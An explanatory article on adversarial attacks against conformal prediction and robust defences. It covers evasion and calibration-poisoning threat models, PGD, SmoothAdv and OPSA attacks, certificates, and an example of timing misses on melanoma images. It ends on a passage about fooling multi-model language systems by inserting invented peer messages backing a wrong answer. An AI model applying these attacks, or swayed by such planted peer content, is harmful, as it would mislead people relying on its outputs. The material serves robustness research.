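# Adversarial attacks on conformal prediction and robust conformal methods

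## Conformal prediction and the attackers it may face

Conformal prediction is a statistical technique for expressing how uncertain a predictive model is about a particular answer. It returns a set of candidate answers, called the prediction set, which contains the true answer with a probability the user chooses beforehand, such as 90%. For example, a classifier of skin lesions might return "mole or melanoma" instead of just "mole". The technique works with any predictive model and doesn't assume that the data's distribution has a particular form. Its mathematical framework goes back to a 2005 book by Vladimir Vovk and co-authors, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives a textbook account.

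The method guarantees the chosen probability only if the labelled examples used to set its cut-off and the examples it is later applied to are statistically interchangeable. An attacker who tampers with either group can break this condition. The prediction sets may then miss the true answer far more often than the user allowed for, or grow until they contain nearly every possible answer. Research on such attacks, and on versions of conformal prediction that withstand them, covers image classifiers, graphs, regression and calibration data spread across several institutions.

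### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The target coverage is 1−α, where α is the error rate the user will tolerate. Split conformal prediction, the most widely used variant, uses separate data for training and calibration. It has four steps.

1. Train a model on one part of the data.
2. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is high when label y fits input x badly according to the model. Compute it for n held-out examples, each with its true label. These examples form the calibration set.
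3. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q. The brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input x, try every possible label and admit each one with s(x, y) ≤ q.

With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because (99+1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose it is 0.70.

What 0.70 means depends on the score. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, give the two that dominate work on classification. The simpler one, HPS, is one minus the probability that the model assigns to the label:

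HPS(x, y) = 1 − π_y(x)

Other papers call the same score THR or TPS. With HPS and a threshold of 0.70, a label enters the set when its probability is at least 0.30. If the model gives a photograph the probabilities cat 0.50, dog 0.32, fox 0.12 and rabbit 0.06, the scores are 0.50, 0.68, 0.88 and 0.94, and the prediction set is {cat, dog}. If the model gives each animal a probability of 0.25 for another photograph, the prediction set is empty. An empty set is valid because it counts as a miss, and the error rate α allows for some misses.

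Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, note that HPS gives the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard groups of inputs too rarely and easy ones too often. The cumulative score APS (adaptive prediction sets) is a remedy. It adds up the probabilities of all labels that the model ranks above y, then adds a random fraction u, between 0 and 1, of the probability of y itself:

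APS(x, y) = (sum of π_k(x) over all labels k with π_k(x) > π_y(x)) + u · π_y(x)

For the photograph above, the dog's score is 0.50 + 0.32u and the fox's is 0.82 + 0.12u. The random fraction u breaks ties, so coverage can match its target exactly. APS needs its own calibration because the 0.70 in the example applies only to HPS.

In regression, the usual first choice of score is the absolute residual, s(x, y) = |y − f(x)|, where f(x) is the model's prediction. The prediction set is the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q, which has the same width for every input. Many papers on robustness use a conformity score instead, which reverses the sign, so that high values mean a good fit and the set includes every label that scores at or above a low quantile.

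### Why the sets cover the truth, and in what sense

The proof uses the rank of the new example's score, computed with its true label, when it is pooled with the 99 calibration scores. If the hundred examples are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering, the new score is equally likely to hold any of the hundred ranks (leaving ties aside). The true label enters the prediction set exactly when its score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score, which means that it is among the 90 lowest of the hundred. The probability of this is 90/100. For general n and α, the same argument gives a coverage probability of at least 1−α and, without ties, at most 1−α + 1/(n+1). Examples drawn independently from one distribution are exchangeable, as are examples drawn without replacement from a finite pool. The proof holds regardless of the model's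 quality, but the score function must treat calibration and test examples alike, which is why the calibration set must stay out of training.

The resulting coverage is marginal, meaning it is averaged over inputs and calibration sets. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate the averaging over inputs with a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. Sets that always cover the truth in group A and never in group B have 90% coverage. Guaranteeing coverage of 1−α for every individual input is impossible in general. An unlucky calibration set gives a threshold that stays somewhat too low for as long as the system runs. With 99 calibration points and α = 0.1, the long-run coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend around 1,000 points, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92%.

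A poor model makes the prediction sets larger but does not harm coverage. If the scores are pure noise, each set is a random sample of the labels, just large enough to contain the true label as often as required. An attacker can target the exchangeability of the data, which makes the sets valid, or the score, which makes them useful.

### Where an attacker can interfere

A threat model specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) divides attacks on conformal prediction by when they occur. Evasion attacks change a test input after the model and threshold are in place, while poisoning attacks change the data before then.

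In an evasion attack, the adversary usually moves the clean input x to some x̃ in a perturbation ball B(x), the set of all inputs within distance r of x. The true label stays the same because the change is meant to be too small to alter what the picture shows. The shape of the ball depends on the norm used to measure distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, the ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports tests with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, which lets every colour value in an image shift by up to eight of its 255 steps. Shifting all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by that amount gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74 and an ℓ1 length of about 96. Radii in different norms are therefore not comparable, and a guarantee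 for one ball implies little about a ball with a similar radius in another norm.

Norm balls do not suit all data. For binary data, such as a list of the words in a document or the links in a graph, Zargarbashi and colleagues instead let the attacker turn at most r_a zeros into ones and at most r_d ones into zeros. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) considers attackers on computer networks, who can alter only the traffic features they control. Whatever changes the attacker may make, the perturbed input is no longer exchangeable with the clean calibration data, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes, so the rank argument, which requires exchangeability, no longer applies.

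An attacker can poison the training data or the calibration data. Poisoned training data give a bad model, but coverage still holds if the calibration and test data are clean. Poisoned calibration data change the threshold itself, so coverage can fail. Zargarbashi and colleagues let the attacker alter at most k calibration points, either by perturbing their features within a ball or by flipping their labels. Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, limit the total number of inserted examples, deleted examples and flipped labels, with separate limits for the training and calibration data. Changing an example's features counts as one deletion and one insertion, however large the change.

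Attackers have a third opening when no single party holds the calibration data. In federated calibration, several clients, such as hospitals, score their own patients' records with a shared model and send only a summary to a server, which computes a common threshold. Kang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction*, study Byzantine clients, a distributed computing term for participants that may report anything. Honest clients send a histogram of their scores, while malicious ones can send any histogram. The study assumes that malicious clients are fewer than honest ones and cannot lie about how many examples they hold, because the server already knows those numbers from the training phase. The same model covers negligence, since a hospital with badly corrupted records may unintentionally send misleading statistics.

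### Missing the truth, or drowning it

Most of this literature assumes that the attacker wants to reduce coverage. An evasion attack does this by pushing the true label out of the prediction set, which is a different task from fooling the classifier. Suppose the photograph from before shows a cat. An attacker who makes "dog" the most probable label causes a misclassification, but the set {dog, cat} still covers the truth. To remove "cat" from the set, the attacker must lower its probability from 0.50 to below 0.30. If the photograph shows a dog instead, the classifier is already wrong, but the set includes "dog" by a margin of only 0.02, so a tiny drop in its probability is enough to lose coverage. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) report in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* that imperceptible perturbations can drastically reduce measured coverage.

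The other aim is to make the sets uselessly large. Such an attack need not violate the coverage guarantee, because a set that contains every label always contains the true one. It harms whoever has to act on the sets, such as a radiologist whose software no longer rules anything out. In the running example, evasion can put at most three labels in a set, because probabilities sum to one and a label needs at least 0.30 to be included. A defence that raises the threshold to 0.95 to protect coverage would raise that limit to twenty labels.

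Calibration poisoning can serve both aims, as in the simple case where the attacker can set the scores of a few calibration points at will. Moving five of the highest of the 99 scores to the bottom of the list makes the old 85th score the threshold, in 90th place, and coverage on clean inputs falls from 90% to 85%. Moving five of the lowest to the top makes the old 95th score the threshold, and the sets grow. If the attacker gives ten points the maximum score of 1, only 89 unaltered scores remain, so the threshold becomes 1 and every set contains every label.

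Scholten and Günnemann call a prediction set coverage reliable if no attack within the threat model can remove a label from it, and size reliable if no such attack can add one. Both properties apply to the set for a single input, whereas coverage is an average.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker who has the model's weights can compute the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels and follow it. Without the weights, the attacker has to infer the direction from the model's outputs. An attacker who knows the threshold can tell how much the score has to change. If the true label scores 0.68 and the threshold is 0.70, an increase of just over 0.02 excludes the label from the prediction set. To exclude the true label, the attacker also has to know what it is or guess it from the model's prediction.

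*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (Bao, Dang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can enlarge prediction sets without knowing the threshold. The attacker uses the model and the true label to maximize a smoothed count of the labels that fit the input at least as well as the true one does. This calculation uses neither α nor the threshold, so the same perturbation is meant to work at any coverage level the defender chooses.

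An attacker might also know the random numbers a method uses. APS uses one for each input, and randomized smoothing, a defence that averages the score over random noise, uses many. Yan and colleagues point out that coverage still holds with random scores as long as calibration and test scores remain independent and identically distributed. But their bound on sampling error holds with high probability for an input that does not depend on the noise. An attacker who could predict the random seed could choose an input for which the draws are misleading, and the bound would not apply. Smoothed defences of this type therefore assume that the noise stays secret until the attacker has fixed the perturbation.

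### Robust coverage and certificates

A defence against evasion aims at robust coverage. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski define it as follows, with C̄ for the robust prediction set and (x, y) for a clean test example:

P( y ∈ C̄(x̃) for every x̃ ∈ B(x) ) ≥ 1 − α

The probability is over the draw of the calibration set and the clean example. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) puts "for every" outside the probability. Read literally, this is a weaker requirement, that coverage is at least 1−α for each fixed perturbation. If there are ten equally common kinds of image, each vulnerable to a different one of ten perturbations, then applying any one perturbation to all images makes a tenth of the sets miss the true label and leaves 90% coverage. But an attacker who looks at each image first and picks the matching perturbation makes all of the sets miss. Protection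 against a real adversary therefore requires "for every" to be inside the probability. The paper's proofs do establish this stronger guarantee, because they bound the score over the whole ball at once.

Robust coverage does not depend on how the attacker finds x̃. Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) accordingly state their guarantee in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* for ℓ2-bounded noise from any attack algorithm. Robust coverage is still marginal, meaning that it is averaged over clean inputs and calibration sets. It also does not limit the size of the prediction sets, so a method that always returns every label satisfies it trivially. A claim of robust coverage therefore means little unless the set sizes are reported with it.

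For robust coverage, a defender needs to know how far the score can move within the ball. Running attacks cannot establish this, because a stronger attack may exist. A certificate is a proved bound on the score, for instance that no point in the ball scores above 0.78. If the dog in the photograph scores 0.68 on the clean image and the strongest attack tried so far raises this to 0.73, the true worst case lies between 0.73 and 0.78. Preparing for 0.78 protects the defender from stronger attacks that preparing for 0.73 would miss, but it admits some labels needlessly. Zargarbashi and colleagues prefer certificates for this reason, citing heuristic defences that new attacks easily overcame.

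Certificates differ in tightness. Jeary and colleagues distinguish complete verifiers, which compute the exact minimum and maximum of a network's output over the ball, from incomplete but sound ones, whose bounds are valid but may be loose. Exact bounds take a great deal of computation. Loose bounds take less and still preserve the guarantee, but they make the prediction sets larger.

### Reasoning back to the clean input

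At test time the defender sees only x̃, but coverage concerns the clean x. A certificate that starts from x̃ must therefore cover every clean input from which the attacker could have reached x̃. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski call this region the inverted ball, B⁻¹(x̃), and define it as the smallest ball around x̃ that is sure to contain x.

For the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, the inverted ball is the ordinary ball because distance is symmetric. For binary data with separate budgets for additions and deletions, inverting the ball swaps the two budgets. Suppose a spam filter records which words occur in a message, and an attacker may insert up to three words but delete none (r_a = 3, r_d = 0). To cover the original, the defender has to search the messages obtained from x̃ by deleting up to three words and adding none. A defender who searched the attacker's own ball around x̃ would instead examine messages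 with still more words added. If the attacker had inserted anything, the original would not be among them, and the resulting bound would carry no guarantee.

The difficulty disappears if the defender certifies on the calibration set. In an evasion attack, the calibration inputs are clean, so the ordinary ball B(x) around each one is the right region to search. In a poisoning attack, the defender has a corrupted calibration set and a clean test input, and must consider every clean dataset that the attacker could have turned into the corrupted one.

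## Why exchangeability gives no protection against an adversary

The coverage theorem assumes that the test example is exchangeable with the calibration examples. An attacker violates this assumption by replacing the test example with another, so the theorem no longer applies.

### The step that fails

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove coverage by a counting argument that shows where the trouble lies. Take the pooled list of a hundred scores from the rank argument, and call an example "strange" if its score is among the ten highest. The prediction set misses the true label exactly when the test example is strange. The rest of the proof is one line:

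P(test example is strange) = (1/100) · (sum over all 100 examples of P(example i is strange)) ≤ 10/100

The inequality holds under any attack because, by arithmetic, at most ten of the hundred examples can be strange at once. The equality needs exchangeability, which gives every example the same chance of being strange. Under attack, the test example can be one of the strange ones every time.

In the running example the threshold is 0.70. A photograph whose true label has a probability of 0.6 scores 0.4, so the label is in the set. An attacker who lowers that probability to 0.1 raises the score to 0.9, and the label drops out. If the attacker can lower the true label's probability to 0.1 or less on every test input, coverage is zero. The theorem's assumptions still hold for the clean data, and the sets for clean inputs would still have 90% coverage, but the system receives only the altered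 inputs.

The attacker doesn't need to know the threshold to break exchangeability. Any rule that alters the test input but not the calibration inputs treats one example differently from the other 99. Applying the same rule to all 100 would restore exchangeability, which is the idea behind calibrating on attacked data. An attacker who knows the threshold can also make the perturbation depend on the calibration scores, so the test example is no longer independent of them.

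What remains is an identity. For a fixed threshold q, let F_adv(q) be the probability that the true label of an attacked input scores at most q. Then, as *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* sets out,

attacked coverage = F_adv(q), whereas clean coverage = F_clean(q) ≈ 1−α

The target 1−α affects attacked coverage only through the choice of q. Nothing keeps F_adv(q) above zero.

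The same paper calculates how much coverage the strongest attack removes. Let S be the clean score of the true label, and let G be the largest increase the attacker can cause for that example. The loss in coverage is the probability that q − G < S ≤ q. If the attacker can raise every score by exactly 0.05, coverage is lost on inputs with clean scores between 0.65 and 0.70. The loss therefore depends on both how many examples have scores just below the threshold and how far the attacker can raise those scores.

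### Measuring the departure from exchangeability

Statisticians have several ways of handling data that are not exchangeable, and it is natural to try them here. Barber and colleagues bound the loss of coverage without assuming anything about the joint distribution of the data. For ordinary split conformal prediction, their result is

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (1/(n+1)) · (sum over i of d_TV(R, R^i))

Here R is the list of all n+1 scores, and R^i is the same list after swapping the test example with calibration example i. The total variation distance d_TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

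The bound is informative when the shift is mild. Suppose the residuals in a regression problem are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the threshold is about 0.90. If an attacker raises every test residual by 0.05, the clean and attacked residuals are 0.05 apart in total variation. For independent examples at distance d, the swapped lists differ by at most 2d − d², which is 0.0975 here. With 99 calibration examples, the bound guarantees 80.3% coverage, while the actual coverage is 85%.

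The bound is useless in the photograph example. If every attacked score equals 0.9, the clean and attacked scores hardly overlap, so the distance is almost 1 and the bound guarantees only that coverage is at least −9%. Computing the distance on the images instead of the scores loosens the bound further. If the attack adds a faint pattern that never occurs in clean photographs, the distance between the clean and attacked images is 1, even if every score is unchanged.

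Barber and colleagues also let the user give less weight to calibration examples that are less like the test example, such as old ones when the data drift. On Australian electricity data this raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0%, against a target of 90%. Weighting can't help against evasion, because all the calibration examples are equally clean and none is a better match for the attacked example. At distance 1, every choice of weights gives either a trivial prediction set or no coverage guarantee. The method treats the test example's own share of the weight as an infinite score, so the threshold is finite only if the calibration examples hold at least 1−α of the total weight. In that case the bound subtracts at least 1−α from 1−α, which leaves a guarantee of zero or less.

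Barber and colleagues acknowledge that their own result is meaningless when the distance is very large, and that no method can guarantee coverage for a test point that bears no resemblance to the earlier data without a further assumption. Robust conformal methods add the assumption that the attacked input lies close to a clean one that is exchangeable with the calibration set.

### Reweighting the calibration data

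If the test inputs come from a different distribution than the calibration inputs, a defender might correct for the difference. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) weights each calibration score by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often inputs like that one occur at test time than in calibration. In the paper's experiment on the noise made by aircraft wing sections, a shift in the inputs reduced coverage from 90% to 82.2%, and weighting by the true ratio brought it back to 90.8%.

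The guarantee requires that the ratio be known, that test inputs fall only where calibration inputs can also occur, and that the relation between input and label stay the same. An attack can break any of these conditions. Adversarial images may lie where clean images practically never do, so there are no calibration examples there to give more weight. Where attacked inputs overlap with ordinary ones, the relation between input and label tends to change. For example, suppose that 95% of messages with a certain combination of words are legitimate. Once spammers notice that the filter lets these messages through, they start using the same combination, and soon most messages that contain it are spam.

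*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that in standard covariate shift the test distribution is fixed in advance, so it can't depend on the particular calibration data drawn. An attacker who has seen the threshold, however, can choose inputs in response to it. Later work allows the inputs to depend on the calibration data, but in a setting where the statistician controls how those inputs are chosen.

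The intrusion-detection paper tried reweighting on network traffic with randomly perturbed features, estimating the ratio with a classifier trained to tell clean traffic from perturbed traffic. The target coverage was 95%, but on one dataset coverage stayed at 39%. On another it rose from 9% to about 51%, but with larger perturbations three repetitions gave 16%, 73% and 64%. The paper's explanation is that the two kinds of traffic were almost separable, so a few calibration points received nearly all the weight. Tibshirani and colleagues quote a common formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². If one of 99 points has weight 100 and the others have weight 1, the effective sample size is about four. These perturbations were random, and an attacker who optimizes them has no reason to make the ratio easier to estimate.

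### Guarding against every nearby distribution

A more cautious approach is to bound the size of the shift instead of identifying it. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) consider every score distribution within a chosen f-divergence of the clean one. An f-divergence measures how different two distributions are using the ratio between their probabilities. The threshold that suffices for all these distributions is an ordinary quantile of the clean scores, taken at a higher level.

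Total variation is the simplest case. *When Environments Shift* (2026) shows that guaranteed coverage falls by the radius of the ball. To keep 90% coverage at radius 0.05, the defender uses the 95th percentile of the clean scores as the threshold. This is exactly right for the regression example above. But at any radius over 0.10, the required level exceeds 100%, and only the trivial set guarantees 90% coverage. Other divergences, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, are infinite whenever the attack produces scores that clean data never produce.

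The guarantee holds only if the chosen radius is at least as large as the true divergence. Cauchois and colleagues propose a way to estimate plausible shifts from the data, which they call heuristic. Gendler and colleagues object that calibration data contain no information about an attack that hasn't happened yet, so they can't be used to estimate the shift it will cause. They tested the method on attacked CIFAR-10 images with four models, and coverage was below the target for three. Coverage reached the target for the model trained with the most noise, but this was not guaranteed.

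Part of the difficulty is that total variation measures how many points have moved but not how far. An evasion attack typically moves every point a little, which is the worst case for such a measure. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) uses a ball with two parameters, in which every point may move by up to ε and a fraction ρ of the points may move anywhere. Total variation is the case ε = 0. In the regression example, the attack fits inside a ball with ε = 0.05 and ρ = 0 when distance is measured between scores, and adding 0.05 to the threshold restores coverage. This kind of ball is much closer to what an attacker does. The defender must still find out how far the score can move when the input moves by a given amount, which is the hard part for a neural network.

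### The other meaning of "adversarial"

A separate line of work promises coverage on data "chosen by an adversary" and needs no ball at all. It concerns online prediction, where inputs arrive one by one and the true label becomes known after each prediction. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed α with a working value α_t and update it after every round:

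α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the set missed the label and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size, set to 0.005. A miss lowers α_t, which makes the next sets larger, and a success raises it slightly. If α_t falls below zero, the method returns every label, which cannot miss, so α_t stays bounded. Therefore, for any sequence, the share of misses after T rounds differs from α by at most (max(α_1, 1−α_1) + γ)/(Tγ). With α = α_1 = 0.1, the difference is at most about 18 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and 1.8 after 10,000.

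This guarantee applies only to the average over the stream, as *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) stresses, and an attacker can choose which rounds are misses. Suppose a clinic's system examines skin lesions, and every tenth one is a melanoma. The attacker leaves the nine harmless lesions alone, and the sets contain their true labels. During those nine rounds, α_t rises from 0.1 to 0.1045. The attacker then perturbs the image of the melanoma so that its true label drops out of the set, and α_t returns to 0.1. The attacker can repeat this cycle indefinitely, keeping coverage at the guaranteed 90% while the sets exclude the true label of every melanoma.

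The misses can also come in a burst. Each miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, so an attacker who can raise scores above all earlier ones can cause 23 misses in a row before the method outputs the trivial set. α_t then needs about 200 rounds without a miss to return to 0.1, and the patients in those rounds get oversized sets.

A related weakness is that a method could meet the target by returning every label in 90% of rounds and an empty set in the rest. The algorithm in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) rules this out by making coverage approach the target separately for each threshold, among the rounds that used it. It does the same within any groups of inputs that the user specifies, even if the groups overlap. If the clinic named patients over 70 as a group, an attacker could no longer concentrate the misses on them indefinitely. But a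 group has to be defined by the input. "Melanomas" and "attacked images" don't qualify because the system can't recognize them before it answers.

The order of moves also differs. In the game that Bastani and colleagues analyse, the adversary knows the history and the score function but commits to an example before the learner sets that round's threshold. In an evasion attack, the attacker chooses the input after the threshold is set. Online methods handle drifting data well and, if true labels keep arriving, they limit how long an attack can keep causing misses at an unusual rate. However, they give no guarantee for any particular input that an attacker has altered.

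### One attack or every attack

A defender who expects a particular attack can choose a threshold that withstands it. If the attack raises every score by 0.05, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.75 restores 90% coverage. But if another attack within the same perturbation ball raises every score by 0.20, the defender needs a threshold of 0.90. Robust coverage requires a single threshold that works for every attack in the ball. In the intrusion-detection experiments, thresholds calibrated on random perturbations gave coverage near the 95% target on traffic perturbed in the same way, but coverage for one model fell to between 76% and 79% when the attacker could query the model's scores.

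Robust coverage puts "for every" inside the probability, so it allows for an attacker who picks a different perturbation for each image. It also holds against an attacker who sees the threshold before choosing, because the requirement covers every perturbation in the ball for each draw of the calibration set.

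## Attacks on test inputs

An attacker who may move an image anywhere within a perturbation ball still has to find a harmful point. Random noise of the permitted size usually has little effect on an image classifier, because most directions in a space of thousands of colour values hardly affect the score. Most attacks therefore follow the gradient, which gives how fast the score changes with each colour value.

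### Raising the true label's score

To break coverage, the attacker looks for the point in B(x) where the true label's score s(x̃, y) is highest. The standard tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which climbs in this case despite its name. It starts at or near the clean image and repeats one step:

x̃ ← Π( x̃ + η · g )

Here g is a direction that increases the score, η is the step size, and Π moves any point outside the ball to the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ2 ball, g is the gradient scaled to length one. For an ℓ∞ ball, g is the sign of each coordinate of the gradient, so every colour value changes by η in the direction that raises the score.

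In the running example, the network gives the cat photograph probabilities of 0.50 for cat, 0.32 for dog, 0.12 for fox and 0.06 for rabbit. It computes these from raw outputs called logits, one for each label. Lowering the cat's logit raises the cat's HPS score at a rate of 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 per unit. Raising the dog's logit does so at a rate of 0.50 × 0.32 = 0.16, the fox's at 0.06 and the rabbit's at 0.03. The gradient therefore gives most weight to changes that lower the cat's logit and raise that of the dog, the next most probable label. To reduce the cat's probability from 0.50 to 0.30, where the cat is about to leave the prediction set, the attack has to lower its logit by 0.85 relative to the others.

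Ordinary attacks on classifiers maximize the cross-entropy loss, −log π_y(x). This loss and HPS both rise exactly when the true label's probability falls, so the same point in the ball maximizes both, and ordinary attacks also attack coverage. They work against APS too, because when the true label's probability is close to zero, the labels ranked above it have nearly all the probability, and its cumulative score is close to one.

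Gendler and colleagues measured the damage in 2022. They calibrated on clean images for 90% coverage and then ran PGD on every test image. With a VGG-19 network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, coverage fell to about 30%. Their results for ResNet networks with the HPS score were similar:

| Dataset | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Coverage, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
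| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 89.9% | 26.7% | 27.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 71.0% | 12.2% | 29.2% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 75.7% | 19.6% | 38.0% |

The ℓ2 radius was 0.125 for the two CIFAR datasets and 0.25 for ImageNet. A perturbation of length 0.125, spread evenly over a CIFAR image, shifts each colour value by just over half a step on the 0–255 scale.

Under attack, coverage can be higher or lower than accuracy. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the classifier's accuracy on clean images is below 90%, so the threshold has to admit labels other than the top one, and some true labels stay in the set when an attack makes the classifier wrong. The VGG-19 network still classified 55% of the attacked images correctly, but its coverage was only about 30%, probably because its clean accuracy of 93% is above the coverage target. The threshold then admits only labels with a high probability, so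 an attack can remove the true label from the set by lowering the network's confidence, even if that label is still ranked first.

Such figures describe only one attack, and a worse one could lower coverage further. Gendler and colleagues therefore also gave a formula intended as a lower bound on the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction under attack. In *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) found a mistake in its proof, which they describe as a form of overfitting. Zargarbashi and colleagues had repeated the mistake in 2024. Massena, Andéol and colleagues avoid it in their own bound by using a separate set of evaluation data.

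### Attacking a smoothed score

Plain PGD is poorly suited to attacking randomized smoothing because it follows the gradient at a single point, while the smoothed score depends on many noisy copies of that point.

SmoothAdv, a variant of PGD, draws a batch of noise vectors, computes the gradient at each noisy copy of the input and steps along the average. For HPS, this average estimates the gradient of the noise-averaged score, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. With 64 noise vectors, each step requires 64 gradients instead of one.

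Gendler and colleagues used SmoothAdv to attack smoothed HPS scores, with a threshold calibrated on clean images and not enlarged. Coverage was 86.8% on CIFAR-10, 87.1% on CIFAR-100 and 88.1% on ImageNet, far above the 27% to 38% for unsmoothed scores. Smoothing explains only part of this difference, because the networks behind the smoothed scores were also trained on noisy images, which by itself makes a network harder to attack. On CIFAR-10 that training cut clean accuracy from 89.9% to 75.2%, and the prediction sets were larger. Gendler and colleagues also suggest that a better attack on smoothed scores than SmoothAdv might lower coverage further.

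Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, found that conformal prediction keeps more of its coverage under attack when the system adds noise once to each input, even with no other protection. As long as the noise is fresh each time, the attacker can make the true label less likely to enter the set, but can't determine in advance whether it will.

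### Enlarging the sets

An attacker who wants to make prediction sets too large to be useful, rather than make them miss the true label, faces two difficulties. The number of labels in a set changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. It also depends on the threshold, which the attacker may not know.

Bao and colleagues address both in OPSA (optimal size attack). They replace the count of labels with a soft set size. With the sign of their score reversed to match the convention used here, it is

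M(x; q) = sum over all labels k of σ( (q − s(x, k)) / T )

The sigmoid function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A label scoring far below the threshold q adds nearly 1 to the sum, one scoring far above it adds nearly 0, and one scoring exactly q adds one half. The temperature T sets how gradual the rise is. As T shrinks towards zero, M approaches the true set size.

OPSA replaces the unknown threshold with the true label's score on the perturbed image, s(x̃, y). This makes sense because any prediction set that contains the true label must also contain every label with a lower score. Increasing the number of lower-scoring labels therefore increases the minimum size of such a set, whatever α the defender chose.

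Suppose an attack on the cat photograph changes the probabilities to dog 0.32, fox 0.26, cat 0.24 and rabbit 0.18. On the clean image, cat had the lowest score, so a set containing only cat could cover the true label. After the attack, any set that contains cat must also contain dog and fox. With HPS and T = 0.1, the soft set size rises from 0.68 to 2.09.

The algorithm is PGD with a new objective:

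1. Start from a random perturbation in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the soft set size, with the true label's current score as the threshold.
3. Take a step uphill.
4. Project the perturbation back into the ball, and keep all colour values within their valid range.
5. Repeat until the perturbation settles or the iteration limit is reached.

In practice Bao and colleagues use the Adam optimizer, which adapts the step sizes, instead of plain gradient steps. They ran ten iterations with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and T = 1. The networks had all trained on attacked images, each by a different method. These are the average set sizes on CIFAR-10, where ten labels is the maximum and the target coverage is 90%:

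| Training method | Clean images | PGD, 40 steps | AutoAttack | OPSA, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (a single gradient step) | 2.00 | 7.07 | 5.77 | 7.29 |
| PGD | 4.15 | 4.47 | 4.16 | 4.50 |
| TRADES | 1.51 | 3.97 | 2.66 | 4.02 |
| MART | 1.29 | 5.19 | 3.95 | 5.40 |
| BETA | 7.06 | 6.84 | 7.71 | 7.34 |

OPSA gives the largest sets in the first four rows, but its lead over PGD is only 0.03 to 0.22 labels. Its lead over AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, is much larger. But AutoAttack causes more errors, cutting the accuracy of the FGSM-trained network to 24%, compared with 30% for OPSA. An attack needs to raise only one wrong label above the true one to cause an error, while OPSA is designed to raise as many as possible. OPSA is also fast, taking 26 seconds in a timing test on CIFAR-100, compared with 20 for ten-step PGD and 1,596 for AutoAttack.

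All these set sizes come from experiments in which Bao and colleagues attacked the calibration images as well as the test images, which keeps the two exchangeable. Coverage therefore stayed near 90%, and the attacks only made the sets larger. If the threshold is calibrated on clean images, the same perturbation can instead produce a small set that omits the true label. In the cat example, the attacked scores are dog 0.68, fox 0.74, cat 0.76 and rabbit 0.82. At the clean threshold of 0.70, the set is {dog}. If the defender had calibrated on attacked images and obtained a threshold of 0.78, the set would be {dog, fox, cat}.

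Recalibration can also make an attack appear to shrink the sets. For the PGD-trained network on mini-ImageNet, the average set had 56.6 labels on clean images and 40.0 under OPSA, with the threshold recalibrated for each. Comparing attacks with each other is therefore more informative than comparing them with clean images. Bao and colleagues also use OPSA to train networks that give smaller sets under attack. Such training needs a measure of set size as well as accuracy. *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* reports that TRADES and MART improve accuracy under attack but often enlarge the sets.

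### Wrong answers from peers

In systems built from several language models, each model may read the others' answers before giving its own. An attacker can exploit this without changing the question. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated models on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. At test time they added six short messages from invented peers to the prompt, all supporting the same wrong option.

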